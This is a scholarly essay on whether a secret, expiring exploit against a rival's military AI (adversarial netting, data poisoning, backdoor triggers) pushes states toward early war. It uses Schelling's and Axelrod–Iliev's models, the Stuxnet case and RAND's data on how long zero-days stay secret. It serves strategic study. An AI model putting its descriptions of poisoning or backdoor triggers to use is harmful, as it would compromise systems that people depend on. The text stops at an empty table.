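# Exploitable Rival AI and the Incentive to Strike First

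## The question and the ideas it needs

Armed forces are using artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, read sensor data and sort intelligence, and their rivals are looking for ways to make it fail. A flaw in such a system may not last long, because engineers repair software and armies replace models. A state that has found a way to fool a rival's AI may therefore have only a temporary advantage. The prospect of losing it could give the state a reason to act sooner, and in the worst case to start a war that would otherwise have come later or not at all.

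Suppose two states, A and B, are in a crisis over a disputed strait. B relies on an AI model to find A's missile launchers in satellite and drone images. A's engineers discover that a certain pattern of netting over a launcher makes the model report an empty field. They also learn that B will replace the model in about six weeks, and they expect the new one to detect the launchers despite the netting. Until then, A could move and fire its launchers with much less fear of losing them. A's leaders had planned to wait and negotiate. Would they still do so, or would they strike before B replaces the model?

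The argument that A will attack early has four steps. A believes the weakness exists, expects it to vanish, expects a large gain from using it before the fighting or at the start of it, and therefore attacks earlier than it otherwise would. Any of these steps can fail. The engineers may have tested the netting on an out-of-date copy of the model, or the new model may turn out to make the same mistake. B may have spotters and radar that find the launchers anyway. A's leaders may also believe everything their engineers tell them and still think a war over the strait isn't worth fighting.

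No known war began for this reason, so the evidence has to come from cases that each test part of the chain. These include records of how long software flaws stay secret, two real penetrations of an enemy's equipment, a wargame, and a series of attacks on a Go program that plays better than any human.

Using an exploit early is different from starting a war early. A could use its six weeks to shift launchers quietly into better positions and never fire one. Or A might have already decided on war for other reasons and would just add the netting to its plan for the first night. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a scholarly roundtable, reports that the US government has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 operation against Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. So states do combine such tools with force,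 but nothing in the acknowledgement suggests that a perishable cyber advantage set the date of either operation.

A and B also face different pressures. A has an opportunity that is about to close. B, if it suspects that A can blind its model, fears being disarmed and may want to use its weapons while it can still aim them. (A related idea, the capability/vulnerability paradox, holds that the digital tools that strengthen a force also give its enemy something to attack.) A is under pressure only if it thinks it has a working exploit. B is under pressure whenever it suspects that A has one, even if the suspicion is false, but not from an exploit it has never imagined.

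### Exploits and the flaws behind them

An *exploit* is a working means of using a weakness in a rival's system to spy on it, disable it or deceive it. Suppose the server that feeds pictures to B's model has a bug that makes it run commands hidden in an image file when the file's header gives a false length. The doctored file is an exploit. A bug that the server's maker doesn't yet know about is a *zero-day*, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. People also call an exploit for such a bug a zero-day.

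The netting, by contrast, works without anyone breaking into a computer. It is an *adversarial attack*, an input or behaviour designed to make a machine-learned system err. *Data poisoning* happens earlier, while the model is still learning. For example, an agent adds several thousand photographs of launchers labelled "farm machinery" to the training data, and the model learns the error. A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger, planted by poisoning or other means. B's model might pass every test B runs and still overlook any vehicle with a small yellow square on its roof.

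Armed forces have a plain motive for this kind of work. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that an army weakens the help AI can give a rival's commanders when it attacks the rival's data collection or degrades its data. How long the advantage lasts is a separate question, and an exploit's chance of surviving while held in reserve (its persistence) may differ from its chance of surviving use (its stealth).

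### Why striking first can look attractive

A *first-mover advantage* is the gain from attacking first compared with being attacked first. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how it affects two sides that would both rather not fight. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and so on. A *pre-emptive* attack is one made because the rival seems about to strike.

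Schelling built a small model to test whether such fears feed on each other until somebody attacks, and found that between two calculating players they do not. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack *h*, and being surprised −*h*. Each side also has a known probability *p* of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident. With *h* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.2 on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. With *p* at 0.8 on both sides, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Both choose to hold back while each side's *p* is below 1 − *h*, and in that range mutual fear adds nothing to the risk of attack. If either side's *p* rises above that threshold, the other must attack to protect itself, and the first, seeing this, attacks as well.

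Schelling also gives a version for sides with unequal stakes, and it shows where an exploit would bite. Write *g* for what a side gains by surprising its rival and *l* for what it loses by being surprised. That side holds back as long as the odds of an unprovoked attack by the rival, *p*/(1 − *p*), stay below (1 − *g*)/*l*. A's exploit raises A's *g*, while the flaw in B's model raises B's *l*. If *g* and *l* both start at 0.5, each side will put up with a probability of attack of up to 50 per cent. Raise A's gain to 0.9 and A's tolerance falls to about 17 per cent. Raise B's loss to 2, on the ground that B would be blind as well as surprised, and B's tolerance falls to 20 per cent. These inputs are invented, but the direction is general: a nervous moment that A and B would once have sat out becomes one in which somebody shoots. (If *g* rose above 1, A would prefer a surprise attack to peace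 and would not need to fear B at all.)

Schelling assumes that the players know each other's numbers, but if A's exploit is secret, B cannot see that A's gain has gone up. Schelling also argues that a state may profit from visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise attack. He gives the example of two distrustful partners with separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. A cannot easily follow this advice, because the equivalent would be telling B about the netting, and A would then lose the exploit.

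Fear snowballs again once nerves or faulty machines can cause an attack. If fear makes the householder more likely to fire by accident, the burglar notices and becomes more afraid too. Schelling's military equivalent is a warning system that can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. A government that grows more afraid of surprise will act on thinner evidence, so a false alarm is more likely to make it attack. Its rival then has reason to act on thinner evidence too. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts across the region, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin the alarm for the start of a war sounded. An officer caught the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. A government that suspects tampering with the AI behind its warnings would have to judge whether an alarm was false with less evidence.

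An attack is *preventive* when the rival is not about to strike but the attacker expects its own position to be worse later. Bismarck called this committing suicide from fear of death, but he also thought it foolish to let the enemy choose the moment once war seemed inevitable. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) cites both remarks. A's temptation in the strait is mostly preventive, since A fears the new model and not an attack. B's fear of being disarmed is pre-emptive. In a crisis the two motives can reinforce each other, because A may reasonably wonder what B will do if it finds out.

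*Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. Schelling argues that it depends much more on whether forces can survive a first strike and retaliate than on how many there are, so 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. An exploit could prevent retaliation even if every bomber survived, by stopping the crews from finding their targets or receiving their orders.

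The political scientist Robert Jervis treated this problem as part of a larger one, the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. B's model protects B by finding A's launchers, and threatens A for the same reason. In Jervis's account, the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence, because a frightened state then can't protect itself without threatening its neighbour. States that can absorb an attack have more time and more room for error, so they can wait to see what the other side does. By that reasoning, B can best guard against its own panic by keeping a force that can still fight, though somewhat less well, with the AI switched off.

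Jervis also insisted that leaders act on their perceived vulnerability, which may differ from their actual vulnerability. In 1914 the continental powers hurried to attack because they believed that whoever moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Nobody held such a belief about war at sea, since everyone knew what submarines, mines and coastal fortifications would do to an attacker, so each navy prepared to defend. With exploits, A cannot test one on B's live system very often without giving it away. A may have to decide whether to strike on the strength of a laboratory result, and mistaken confidence in that result would push A just as hard as justified confidence.

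### How often wars begin this way

There is considerable historical evidence for the sceptic's view. In a 1995 study subtitled *Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. He counted only wars in which the attacker struck because it expected to be attacked very soon. Betts (2003), in *Striking First*, gives the count as three in the past century and thinks pre-emption is so rare because governments can seldom tell whether a rival's mobilisation is the start of an attack or a frightened precaution. A government that strikes first accepts the certain harm of a war to prevent an attack that might not be coming.

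Betts approves of only one of the three, Israel's attack in 1967. He thinks American forces almost certainly would not have moved against China in 1950, whatever Beijing feared, and he treats 1914 as the standard example of pre-emption gone wrong. Israel in 1967 had about as much evidence of a coming attack as any state ever gets. It was also short of time, because it had to call up all its reserves to match Arab numbers and could not keep them out of their civilian jobs for long without risking economic collapse. This temporary strength is the closest any of Reiter's cases comes to an expiring exploit. But Israel also had strong signs of an Arab attack, so the case cannot show what time pressure would do by itself.

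Reiter's count also leaves out preventive wars, the category that A's temptation mostly fits. Betts calls these wars common if judged by the attackers' own reasons. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, found that pre-emptive and preventive wars together made up 29 per cent of the 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. His method was rough. He classed a war as pre-emptive or preventive when a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it, and he could not separate the two types because the databases did not record how imminent the threat was. Still, his share amounts to about 23 wars, and even allowing for differences of period and method, Reiter's three can account for only a small part of them. Fear of a worse position later seems to start wars more often than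 fear of an imminent attack. Lindley also found that the states that began these wars had, on average, less than half the power of the states they attacked, which he takes as a sign of desperation.

Bargaining theory offers another reason for the rarity. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there is normally a range of settlements that each prefers to war. Suppose the strait is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning it, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. A will accept any deal that gives it more than 30, and B will concede up to 70. If striking first adds ten percentage points to either side's chance of winning, the range shrinks to between 40 and 60. If it adds 25, no deal is left. Advantages large enough to outweigh the losses from war are rare, as Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, observes, but smaller ones still narrow the range and can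 contribute to wars of other types. An exploit might therefore help bring about a war that would not be classed as pre-emptive.

A low base rate offers little reassurance between nuclear powers, since a single failure could be catastrophic. The rate is also low partly because governments worked to keep it low. Betts notes that Cold War strategists worried most about mistaken pre-emption. The two superpowers also put missiles in submarines, where a first strike could not easily reach them. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how new weapons could weaken that protection. An attacker might cripple a rival's nuclear command with a cyberattack, betting that the rival would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. An attack meant only to help in a local battle might look like the start of a nuclear strike if it hit a sensor that serves both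 conventional and nuclear forces. A state that feared either could decide to launch on warning, or authorise field commanders to fire if they lost contact with headquarters. Its forces would then be harder to paralyse, but it would have less time to discover that a warning was false.

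## When to use a secret exploit: Stuxnet and the Axelrod–Iliev model

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant in the years up to 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally accepted responsibility. Its makers had a secret way into a rival's machinery and had to choose when to use it, much as A must in the strait. They used it in peacetime, and no war followed.

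A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning a gas in a thin-walled rotor at very high speed. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), a study of the code and the plant, describes two attacks on those rotors. The pressure attack closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the control room saw nothing wrong. Someone uploaded a sample of this attack to an antivirus site in 2007. The speed attack followed in 2009. It drove the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up, through speeds at which they vibrate and may break.

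Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, put this at just over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. They thought Stuxnet could explain the breakages but could not rule out bad manufacturing. Stuxnet stopped being secret in 2010, when a Belarusian antivirus company found it.

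### The value of an exploit

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, January 2014) presents a mathematical model of when to use something like Stuxnet. It extends the model in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979), which covers double agents, spies and broken codes, all of which can deceive an enemy on an important day. Using a double agent may expose him, but the enemy may also discover him while his handlers wait for a better occasion.

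The model divides time into periods, say years. Each year's *stakes*, *s*, are how much the holder would gain by using the exploit that year. The holder knows this year's stakes but, for future years, knows only how often stakes of each size occur. It uses the exploit whenever *s* is at least a chosen *threshold*, *T*, and *G*(*T*) is its average gain in the years when it does. A discount factor, *w*, reduces the value of later gains. If *w* is 0.9, a gain next year is worth nine-tenths of the same gain now. The exploit's persistence, *P*, is its chance of lasting a year if the holder doesn't use it, and its stealth, *S*, is its chance of lasting the year if the holder does.

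Let *V* be what the exploit is worth today. With probability Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) the stakes reach the threshold. The holder then uses the exploit, gains *G*(*T*) on average, and has a chance *S* of still owning a working exploit next year. That exploit would again be worth *V*, since next year's prospects look the same as this year's, so its discounted worth is *wSV*. Otherwise the holder waits and gains nothing, but keeps the exploit with probability *P*, which is worth *wPV*. Together:

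*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)[*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)]*wPV*

Moving every term with *V* in it to the left gives:

*V*[(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)] = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*G*(*T*)

and dividing by the square bracket gives:

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)]

The best threshold is the one that maximizes *V*, and it can also be found by comparing the two choices on a single occasion. Using the exploit now is worth *s* + *wSV*, and waiting is worth *wPV*, so the holder should use it when *s* is greater than *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. Using the exploit lowers its chance of survival by *P* − *S*, and the stakes must outweigh the future value lost as a result.

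### Rolling for stakes

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the formula with stakes set each year by the roll of a fair die. The discount factor is 0.9, and using the exploit halves its chance of surviving, so *S* = *P*/2. With a persistence of 0.9 and a threshold of 3, a roll that meets the threshold has a probability of two-thirds and averages 4.5, so the top of the fraction is 3. The bottom is 0.19 + 0.27, or 0.46, so the exploit is worth 6.52. The table gives the value for other thresholds and levels of persistence, with the best choice in each column in bold.

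| Use the exploit on a roll of | *P* = 0.1 | *P* = 0.6 | *P* = 0.9 | *P* = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | **3.66** | 4.79 | 5.88 | 6.36 |
| 2 or more | 3.52 | **4.87** | 6.32 | 7.02 |
| 3 or more | 3.19 | 4.69 | **6.52** | 7.50 |
| 4 or more | 2.68 | 4.20 | 6.37 | **7.69** |
| 5 or more | 1.98 | 3.33 | 5.64 | 7.33 |
| 6 only | 1.09 | 1.98 | 3.88 | 5.71 |

An exploit with only a one-in-ten chance of lasting the year is worth using on any roll, while one that is certain to last if unused is worth saving for a roll of 4 or higher. The perishable exploit is worth less than half as much as the durable one. Its short life gives its holder little to lose by using it early, but doesn't increase what it can achieve.

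Waiting too long can lose a holder much more than acting too soon. With persistence at 0.9, a holder who uses the exploit on every roll still gets 5.88, about 10 per cent less than the best policy. With persistence at 0.1, a holder who waits for a 6 loses 70 per cent of the value. A government unsure how long its exploit will last therefore has some reason to favour using it early, at least when stakes are spread as evenly as on a die.

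Stealth has the opposite effect. With persistence held at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1 and raises the exploit's value under the best policy from 4.29 to 12.50. When stealth reaches 0.8, it equals persistence (*S* = *P*), so using the exploit doesn't shorten its life and there is no reason to save it.

Most years in international politics bring minor disputes, and a very few bring a war. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by changing the payoffs on the six faces of the die to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With persistence at 0.9 and stealth at 0.45, the best threshold rises from the third face to the fifth, and the average wait doubles from a year and a half to three years. Using the exploit on every roll would now reduce its value by 28 per cent, because a holder who uses it on a 4 may not have it when the 32 comes up. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders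 that a few quiet years are poor evidence of safety, because an attacker may be saving an exploit for something bigger. But if persistence is only 0.1, the best threshold is the lowest face even with these payoffs, because an exploit saved for a bigger occasion will almost certainly have failed by then.

Constant stakes favour using an exploit immediately. Stolen card numbers, for example, are worth about the same to a thief every day. Constant stakes can also help keep the peace. Axelrod pointed out in 1979 that negotiators can divide a troop withdrawal into stages of roughly equal importance, so that neither side has a special reason to spring a surprise at any one stage.

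The formula assumes the same persistence every year, which suits a bug that somebody might stumble on at any time. A's netting is different, because A knows roughly when B will replace the model. Suppose A rolls the die once a week for six weeks, can use the netting only once, and does not discount. A should use it only on a 6 in the first week, on a 5 or 6 in the next three, on a 4 or more in the fifth, and on any roll in the last, so the threshold falls mostly near the known expiry date.

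### Four cases read through the model

Axelrod and Iliev infer that Stuxnet had low persistence from the four zero-days it relied on, and good stealth from the 17 months it went undetected. They also consider the stakes at its target very high. In their model, the best choice under these conditions is to use the exploit as soon as possible, and they think Stuxnet's makers did.

These two estimates are hard to reconcile. Using an exploit can hardly make it last longer, and Axelrod and Iliev describe stealth as the lower of the two probabilities. If Stuxnet survived 17 months of use, it would probably have survived at least as long unused. The advice to use it early still holds, but the better reason is that using it reduced its chance of survival so little.

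Some of the flaws were long-lived. According to Kaspersky's report *Equation Group*, a worm called Fanny was already using two of the exploits in 2008, before they were added to Stuxnet in June 2009 and March 2010. A security magazine described another flaw in 2009, as Computerworld's *Microsoft confirms it missed Stuxnet print spooler zero-day* reports, but Microsoft did not fix it until September 2010. Langner found that Stuxnet attacked the industrial controllers through ordinary product features rather than zero-days. Manufacturers do not patch features quickly, and Langner expected such weaknesses to last for years even after attackers had used them.

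An attack that depends on several flaws can be short-lived even if each flaw is likely to last. Eerke Boiten, a computer scientist at the University of Kent, told Rathi (2014), in *New cyber-attack model helps hackers time the next Stuxnet*, that repairing any one of the four flaws Stuxnet used would have stopped the attack. If each flaw had an independent 90 per cent chance of lasting the year, the chance of all four lasting would be only 66 per cent. Boiten was criticising the model, but *P* can account for this because it describes the whole attack.

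The pressure attack could also have failed without any patch, because it depended on the exact arrangement of the centrifuges. Langner notes that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each group, which would have made the attack useless even if Iran had never discovered it. B's new model would defeat A's netting in the same way.

The change of method in 2009 is harder to reconcile with the model. The speed attack was much easier to detect than the pressure attack, and in the model, lower stealth should make the holder of an exploit more selective about when to use it. The attackers went ahead anyway, with software that spread more widely. Langner speculates that by then they saw some benefit in exposure, since it would show the world what a superpower could do with such a weapon. In the formula, discovery only ends the exploit's useful life, so any benefit from exposure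 would have to be counted as part of the gain.

Stuxnet's stealth was also partly a choice. Langner argues that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each controller they infected, but that Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. The attackers wore the rotors out instead, accepting less damage each time in return for more time before discovery. The model takes *G* and *S* as given, but here the attackers gave up some *G* to get more *S*.

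The second case is a 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran. It reached 30,000 workstations but not the company's critical systems, which were on separate networks. The company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the code suggested haste. Poor stealth is a reason to wait, so Axelrod and Iliev explain the timing by high stakes, since Iran's leaders presumably wanted to show audiences at home and abroad that they were not passive after Stuxnet. That may be right, but the main evidence for high stakes is that Iran acted. It is also unclear whether Iran acted at once, because the attack came about two years after Stuxnet's exposure and outsiders do not know when Iran had the tool ready.

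Chinese military espionage against American companies, which China denies, is hard to explain with the model because it happens even in ordinary years, when the stakes are modest, and vigilant targets often detect it. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its tools to stop working soon or careless targets not to notice for years. Low persistence and high stealth both lower the threshold for using an exploit, so either expectation is consistent with the spying.

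Axelrod and Iliev's last case is an economic one, China's halt of rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. That September a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. Two weeks later China stopped exporting rare earths, which are used in electronics and cars. It supplied 97 per cent of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Axelrod and Iliev judge the cutoff premature. China could probably have kept its hold over the market for many years, but using it openly prompted Japan, the United States and others to invest in production elsewhere. High persistence and low stealth call for waiting until the stakes are very high, and they doubt that the captain's detention was enough. Their judgement assumes that the investments worked. If buyers later returned to cheap Chinese supplies, China gave up less than Axelrod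 and Iliev supposed.

### Tests, or readings after the fact?

Allan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Rathi that the model fits past examples well, but it would be hard to find an example that didn't fit. When a state acts early, one can cite low persistence, high stealth or high stakes as the reason. If none of these applies, as with the rare earths, one can say the state made a mistake. It is reasonable to criticize states' decisions using a model of what they should do, but one can't then count the decisions that match the model as successful predictions. A real test would need estimates of *P*, *S* and the stakes made before anybody looked at the timing.

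Boiten objected more bluntly on a University of Kent blog the week after publication. He pointed out that the case studies never give the variables values, and that some, such as the size of an attack's effect, cannot be measured. He still found the concepts very useful and thought it made sense to talk about them going up or down. His overall assessment seems fair.

The gain from Stuxnet is uncertain even in hindsight. Axelrod and Iliev put the delay to Iran's programme at about six months, while Langner estimated two years. Albright and colleagues found that Iran's output of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were failing, though it stayed well below what they should have produced. Planners could hardly have estimated the gain better beforehand. Persistence is somewhat easier to estimate, since researchers have measured how long software flaws stay secret.

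In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin tried to improve on the model and in doing so showed how little the four cases can settle. They thought the model's idea of stakes was too vague to be useful, because every situation looks high-stakes in a tense political climate. They also objected that the model left out losses, such as the damage to US-German relations after reports that American intelligence had tapped Angela Merkel's phone. They warned that a model without losses may encourage states to use cyber weapons early and often.

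Their version drops the threshold and solves for the best starting date. An exploit brings gains while it stays hidden and losses once the victim finds it. If the gains and losses are steady or shrink over time, it is best to use the exploit immediately if total gains exceed total losses, and never otherwise, because delay reduces a net gain and can't turn a net loss into a gain.

The best date changes when the gains rise and fall at random. Paulson and Griffin simulated 10,000 such histories, each ten steps long, with persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.2. The best date was usually the last one available when the gain moved by 5 at each step, and around the first step when it moved by 50. But they chose each history's best date after seeing the whole history, which no government can do, so the result is not a rule for deciding when to use an exploit.

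They then went back over the same four cases with numbers they had assigned themselves:

- For Stuxnet they set persistence at 0.2 and stealth at 0.8, which would mean that the software was four times as likely to survive being used as being left alone. Immediate use was always best if the gains were fairly stable, but only about 35 per cent of the time if they were volatile.
- For Aramco, immediate use made sense if Iran expected a large gain, or if it expected a smaller gain but thought the future very uncertain.
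- For Chinese espionage, the version with steady gains recommended immediate use, and the version with mildly varying gains almost never did.
- For the rare earths they agreed that China had moved too soon, after assuming an 80 per cent chance at each step that the gains from waiting would rise.

Axelrod and Iliev explain early use of an exploit by its persistence, its stealth and the stakes. Paulson and Griffin can explain the same events by uncertainty about future gains, and persistence made little difference in their espionage runs. This may be partly because their formula multiplies only the first gain by the chance that the exploit survived the wait, and counts all later gains and losses in full. Even so, the four cases fit both explanations, so they don't show which is right.

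### Beyond a single holder and a single exploit

The dice still show whether each factor favors attacking or waiting, but only for one player, because the target in the model never retaliates and never holds an exploit of its own. *A Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Conflict in Cyberspace* (Schramm, Alderson and colleagues, 2012) has two players racing to find the same flaw, which exposes both of them. Whoever finds it may attack at once or spend time building a stronger weapon. Once both have found it, both attack immediately, because the first to use the flaw reveals it and ruins any weapon the other has built on it. A player who alone knows the flaw may do better to wait. In one example, the weapon gains strength each turn up to a limit, the rival has a one-in-five chance per turn of finding the flaw, and the best choice is to wait until the weapon reaches full strength.

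That race makes early use more likely than the one-player model does, but it requires both players to have the same flaw, as two states might if they ran the same commercial software. A's netting doesn't meet this condition, because it works only against B's model and B could not use it against A. Schramm and colleagues also assume that a player who knows the flaw can tell whether the rival knows it too. Real governments would mostly be guessing, and a wrong guess could lead one to attack.

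Axelrod and Iliev also value one exploit at a time, without considering replacements. A state that expects to find another soon loses less by exposing the one it has, so it should be more willing to use it. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers. A larger supply of replacements would be one such advantage. The market for zero-days also encourages earlier use. Axelrod and Iliev reason that as more people search for flaws, someone is more likely to rediscover a given one and sell it to the intended target. That lowers the exploit's persistence and therefore the threshold for using it.

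A more serious difficulty is that the stakes in the model vary at random, regardless of what the exploit's holder does. In a crisis, one side's move changes what the other will do next, and so changes the stakes. If A disables B's AI model on Monday, that affects the stakes on Tuesday. Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that stakes may depend on earlier events, and say this would matter over very short intervals. Crises unfold over such intervals, so the assumption is least reliable in the situations most likely to lead to war.

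The spacing of events also reduces the pressure to strike quickly in a crisis. Axelrod points out in a note to his 1979 article that if the risk of losing a secret is constant per year, it is greater per event in peacetime, when important events are far apart. The holder then has more reason to use the secret on something modest, such as influencing a rival's defence spending. In a crisis, decisions may come a day apart, and waiting a day barely reduces the expected value of an exploit likely to last a year. Only an exploit that might fail within days, or one with a known expiry date like A's, gives the holder much reason to hurry.

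Above all, the formula is a rule for using an exploit and leaves out the losses from starting a war. All the payoffs on the die are positive, so the worst outcome is that the exploit stops working. Suppose using it also meant a war in which the holder lost *c*. The holder should then act only if *s* is greater than *c* + *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. As persistence falls towards zero, the second term disappears but *c* remains. With *c* at 10 and stakes that never go above 6, an attack would not be worthwhile however soon the exploit expired. If A already expects to gain more from the war than it would lose, and has waited only in the hope of a better moment, the approaching deadline removes its reason to wait.

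## How long software exploits stay secret

Few people outside governments and their suppliers see collections of secret exploits, especially ones old enough to show how long exploits stay secret, but the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, obtained the records of one. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, which came from a private research group that the study calls BUSBY to hide its identity. Some of the group's researchers had worked for states, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Ablon and Bogart think the collection resembles what a sophisticated government might hold.

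By the end of the study, software makers had patched the flaws behind 69 of the exploits. Other people had publicly described six more, sometimes without realising that the bug was a security problem, and BUSBY had disclosed eight itself. Sixty-six were still secret and worked on current software. Another 13 relied on flaws in products that their makers no longer updated. Programmers had removed the flaws behind 21 others while revising the code, without anyone reporting them, but those exploits still worked on older versions. The status of the remaining 24 was uncertain.

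### Estimating a lifetime

Averaging only the exploits that had already become public would give too low a figure, because the longest-lived ones were still secret when the records ended. Ablon and Bogart therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way for medical researchers to account for patients who outlive a study. They applied it to the 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were clearly either secret or public. The method follows exploits by age. If 50 are under observation at the age of three years and one becomes public, the estimated chance of staying secret falls by a fiftieth. An exploit that was still secret when the records ended counts as secret up to the age it had reached, and is then dropped from the calculation.

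By this estimate, a quarter of exploits die within 1.51 years, half within 5.07 years, and a quarter live longer than 9.53 years. The records were too short to show when the oldest exploits would die, so Ablon and Bogart calculated the mean by assuming a constant risk, under which a ten-year-old exploit is as likely to die in the coming year as a new one. This gave a mean life of 6.9 years (95 per cent confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8).

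The assumption of constant risk fits fairly well. With a mean of 6.9 years, a quarter of exploits would no longer be secret after 2.0 years, half after 4.8 and three-quarters after 9.6. Real exploits lost their secrecy somewhat faster at first, at about 17 per cent a year for the first year and a half and about 13 per cent a year after that. The holder of a new exploit therefore has slightly more reason to hurry than the holder of one that has already stayed secret for two years.

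Ablon and Bogart looked for features that might predict which exploits would last, such as the type of flaw, the operating system or whether the source code was public. None made a statistically significant difference, though there were so few deaths that the researchers could have missed a real one. The nine exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders seem to have been shorter-lived. Two disappeared when programmers revised the code, and the other seven died at an average age of 1.4 years. One possible reason is that a seller may offer the same flaw to several buyers.

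The study's other well-known figure is that outsiders find and publish about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a year. Ablon and Bogart divided the records into one-year periods, removed the exploits that had died in earlier periods, and took the median share that died. A mean life of 6.9 years implies a loss of about 13 per cent a year, more than twice as much. Part of the gap arises because the stockpile calculation includes exploits of uncertain status and those lost to code revision, which enlarge the stockpile but never count as found. The yearly share also varied widely, and a median ignores the size of the losses in bad years. For a holder deciding whether to wait, 13 per cent is the safer guide.

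### When several people find the same flaw

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public records instead. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. A second party had independently reported 12.7 per cent of these flaws overall, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 for Firefox, 21.9 for Android and 3.5 for OpenSSL. These figures are revised, because the first version counted some duplicates that Google's testing software had generated or that one person had filed twice.

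The OpenSSL figure is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws, and the project's records are incomplete. Heartbleed, OpenSSL's most famous flaw, went unnoticed for about three years before two teams found it within days of each other in 2014, but the records credit only one of them.

In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the second reports came within a month of the first. This may be because several people quickly find the easy flaws, while the rest stay hidden for years. Second reports also become rare once a patch comes out, since reporting a flaw the maker has already fixed earns little credit. If Android's first-month rate of 13.9 per cent had continued for a year, only about 17 per cent of its flaws would have escaped a second finder. That is an extreme case, but Herr and colleagues think their method probably undercounts second reports.

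The 12.7 per cent in *Taking Stock* is close to the 13 per cent implied by RAND's mean life, but the agreement may be a coincidence, because the two studies looked at different flaws. BUSBY's researchers looked for flaws that a customer could use in an operation, and about 60 per cent of those they found were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. The flaws in *Taking Stock* were in open-source software, and the people who found them wanted them repaired. Many bug hunters use fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes, and people running similar fuzzers tend to find the same bugs. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private researchers look for different flaws and use different methods.

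Neither study can detect a second government that finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Outsiders also cannot check the RAND data. Flashpoint, a company that compiles vulnerability data, made that objection and called the rediscovery rate "entirely too low even at first glance".

Logan Brown, chief executive of Exodus Intelligence, which sells zero-days, gave a much shorter estimate. He told Motherboard that an exploit's average shelf life was closer to one year, with a minimum of one month and a maximum of three years. That is hard to reconcile with a collection in which a quarter of the exploits lasted more than nine years. Brown was speaking from experience, and if he had in mind only exploits that had already died, he left out the long-lived ones. His firm's policy may also have shortened some exploits' lives. Ablon and Bogart note that in 2016 Exodus announced it would tell software makers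 about the flaws in its customer feed after 90 days.

Even so, Brown may have been right that exploits were staying secret for less time than before. He said that patching and disclosure had become much more common over the previous five years or so. RAND's average includes exploits found as early as 2002, so it would understate any recent drop.

### From lifetimes to persistence

If the yearly risk is constant, a mean life of *L* years gives a persistence of *P* = e^(−1/*L*). RAND's 6.9 years gives about 0.87, and Brown's one year gives about 0.37. The table also gives *P* for the other estimates, assuming each one's yearly loss applies every year. The last column gives the best threshold in the fair-die example from the previous section, with a discount factor of 0.9 and *S* = *P*/2.

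| Estimate | Mean life or yearly loss | *P* | Use the exploit on a roll of |
|---|---|---|---|
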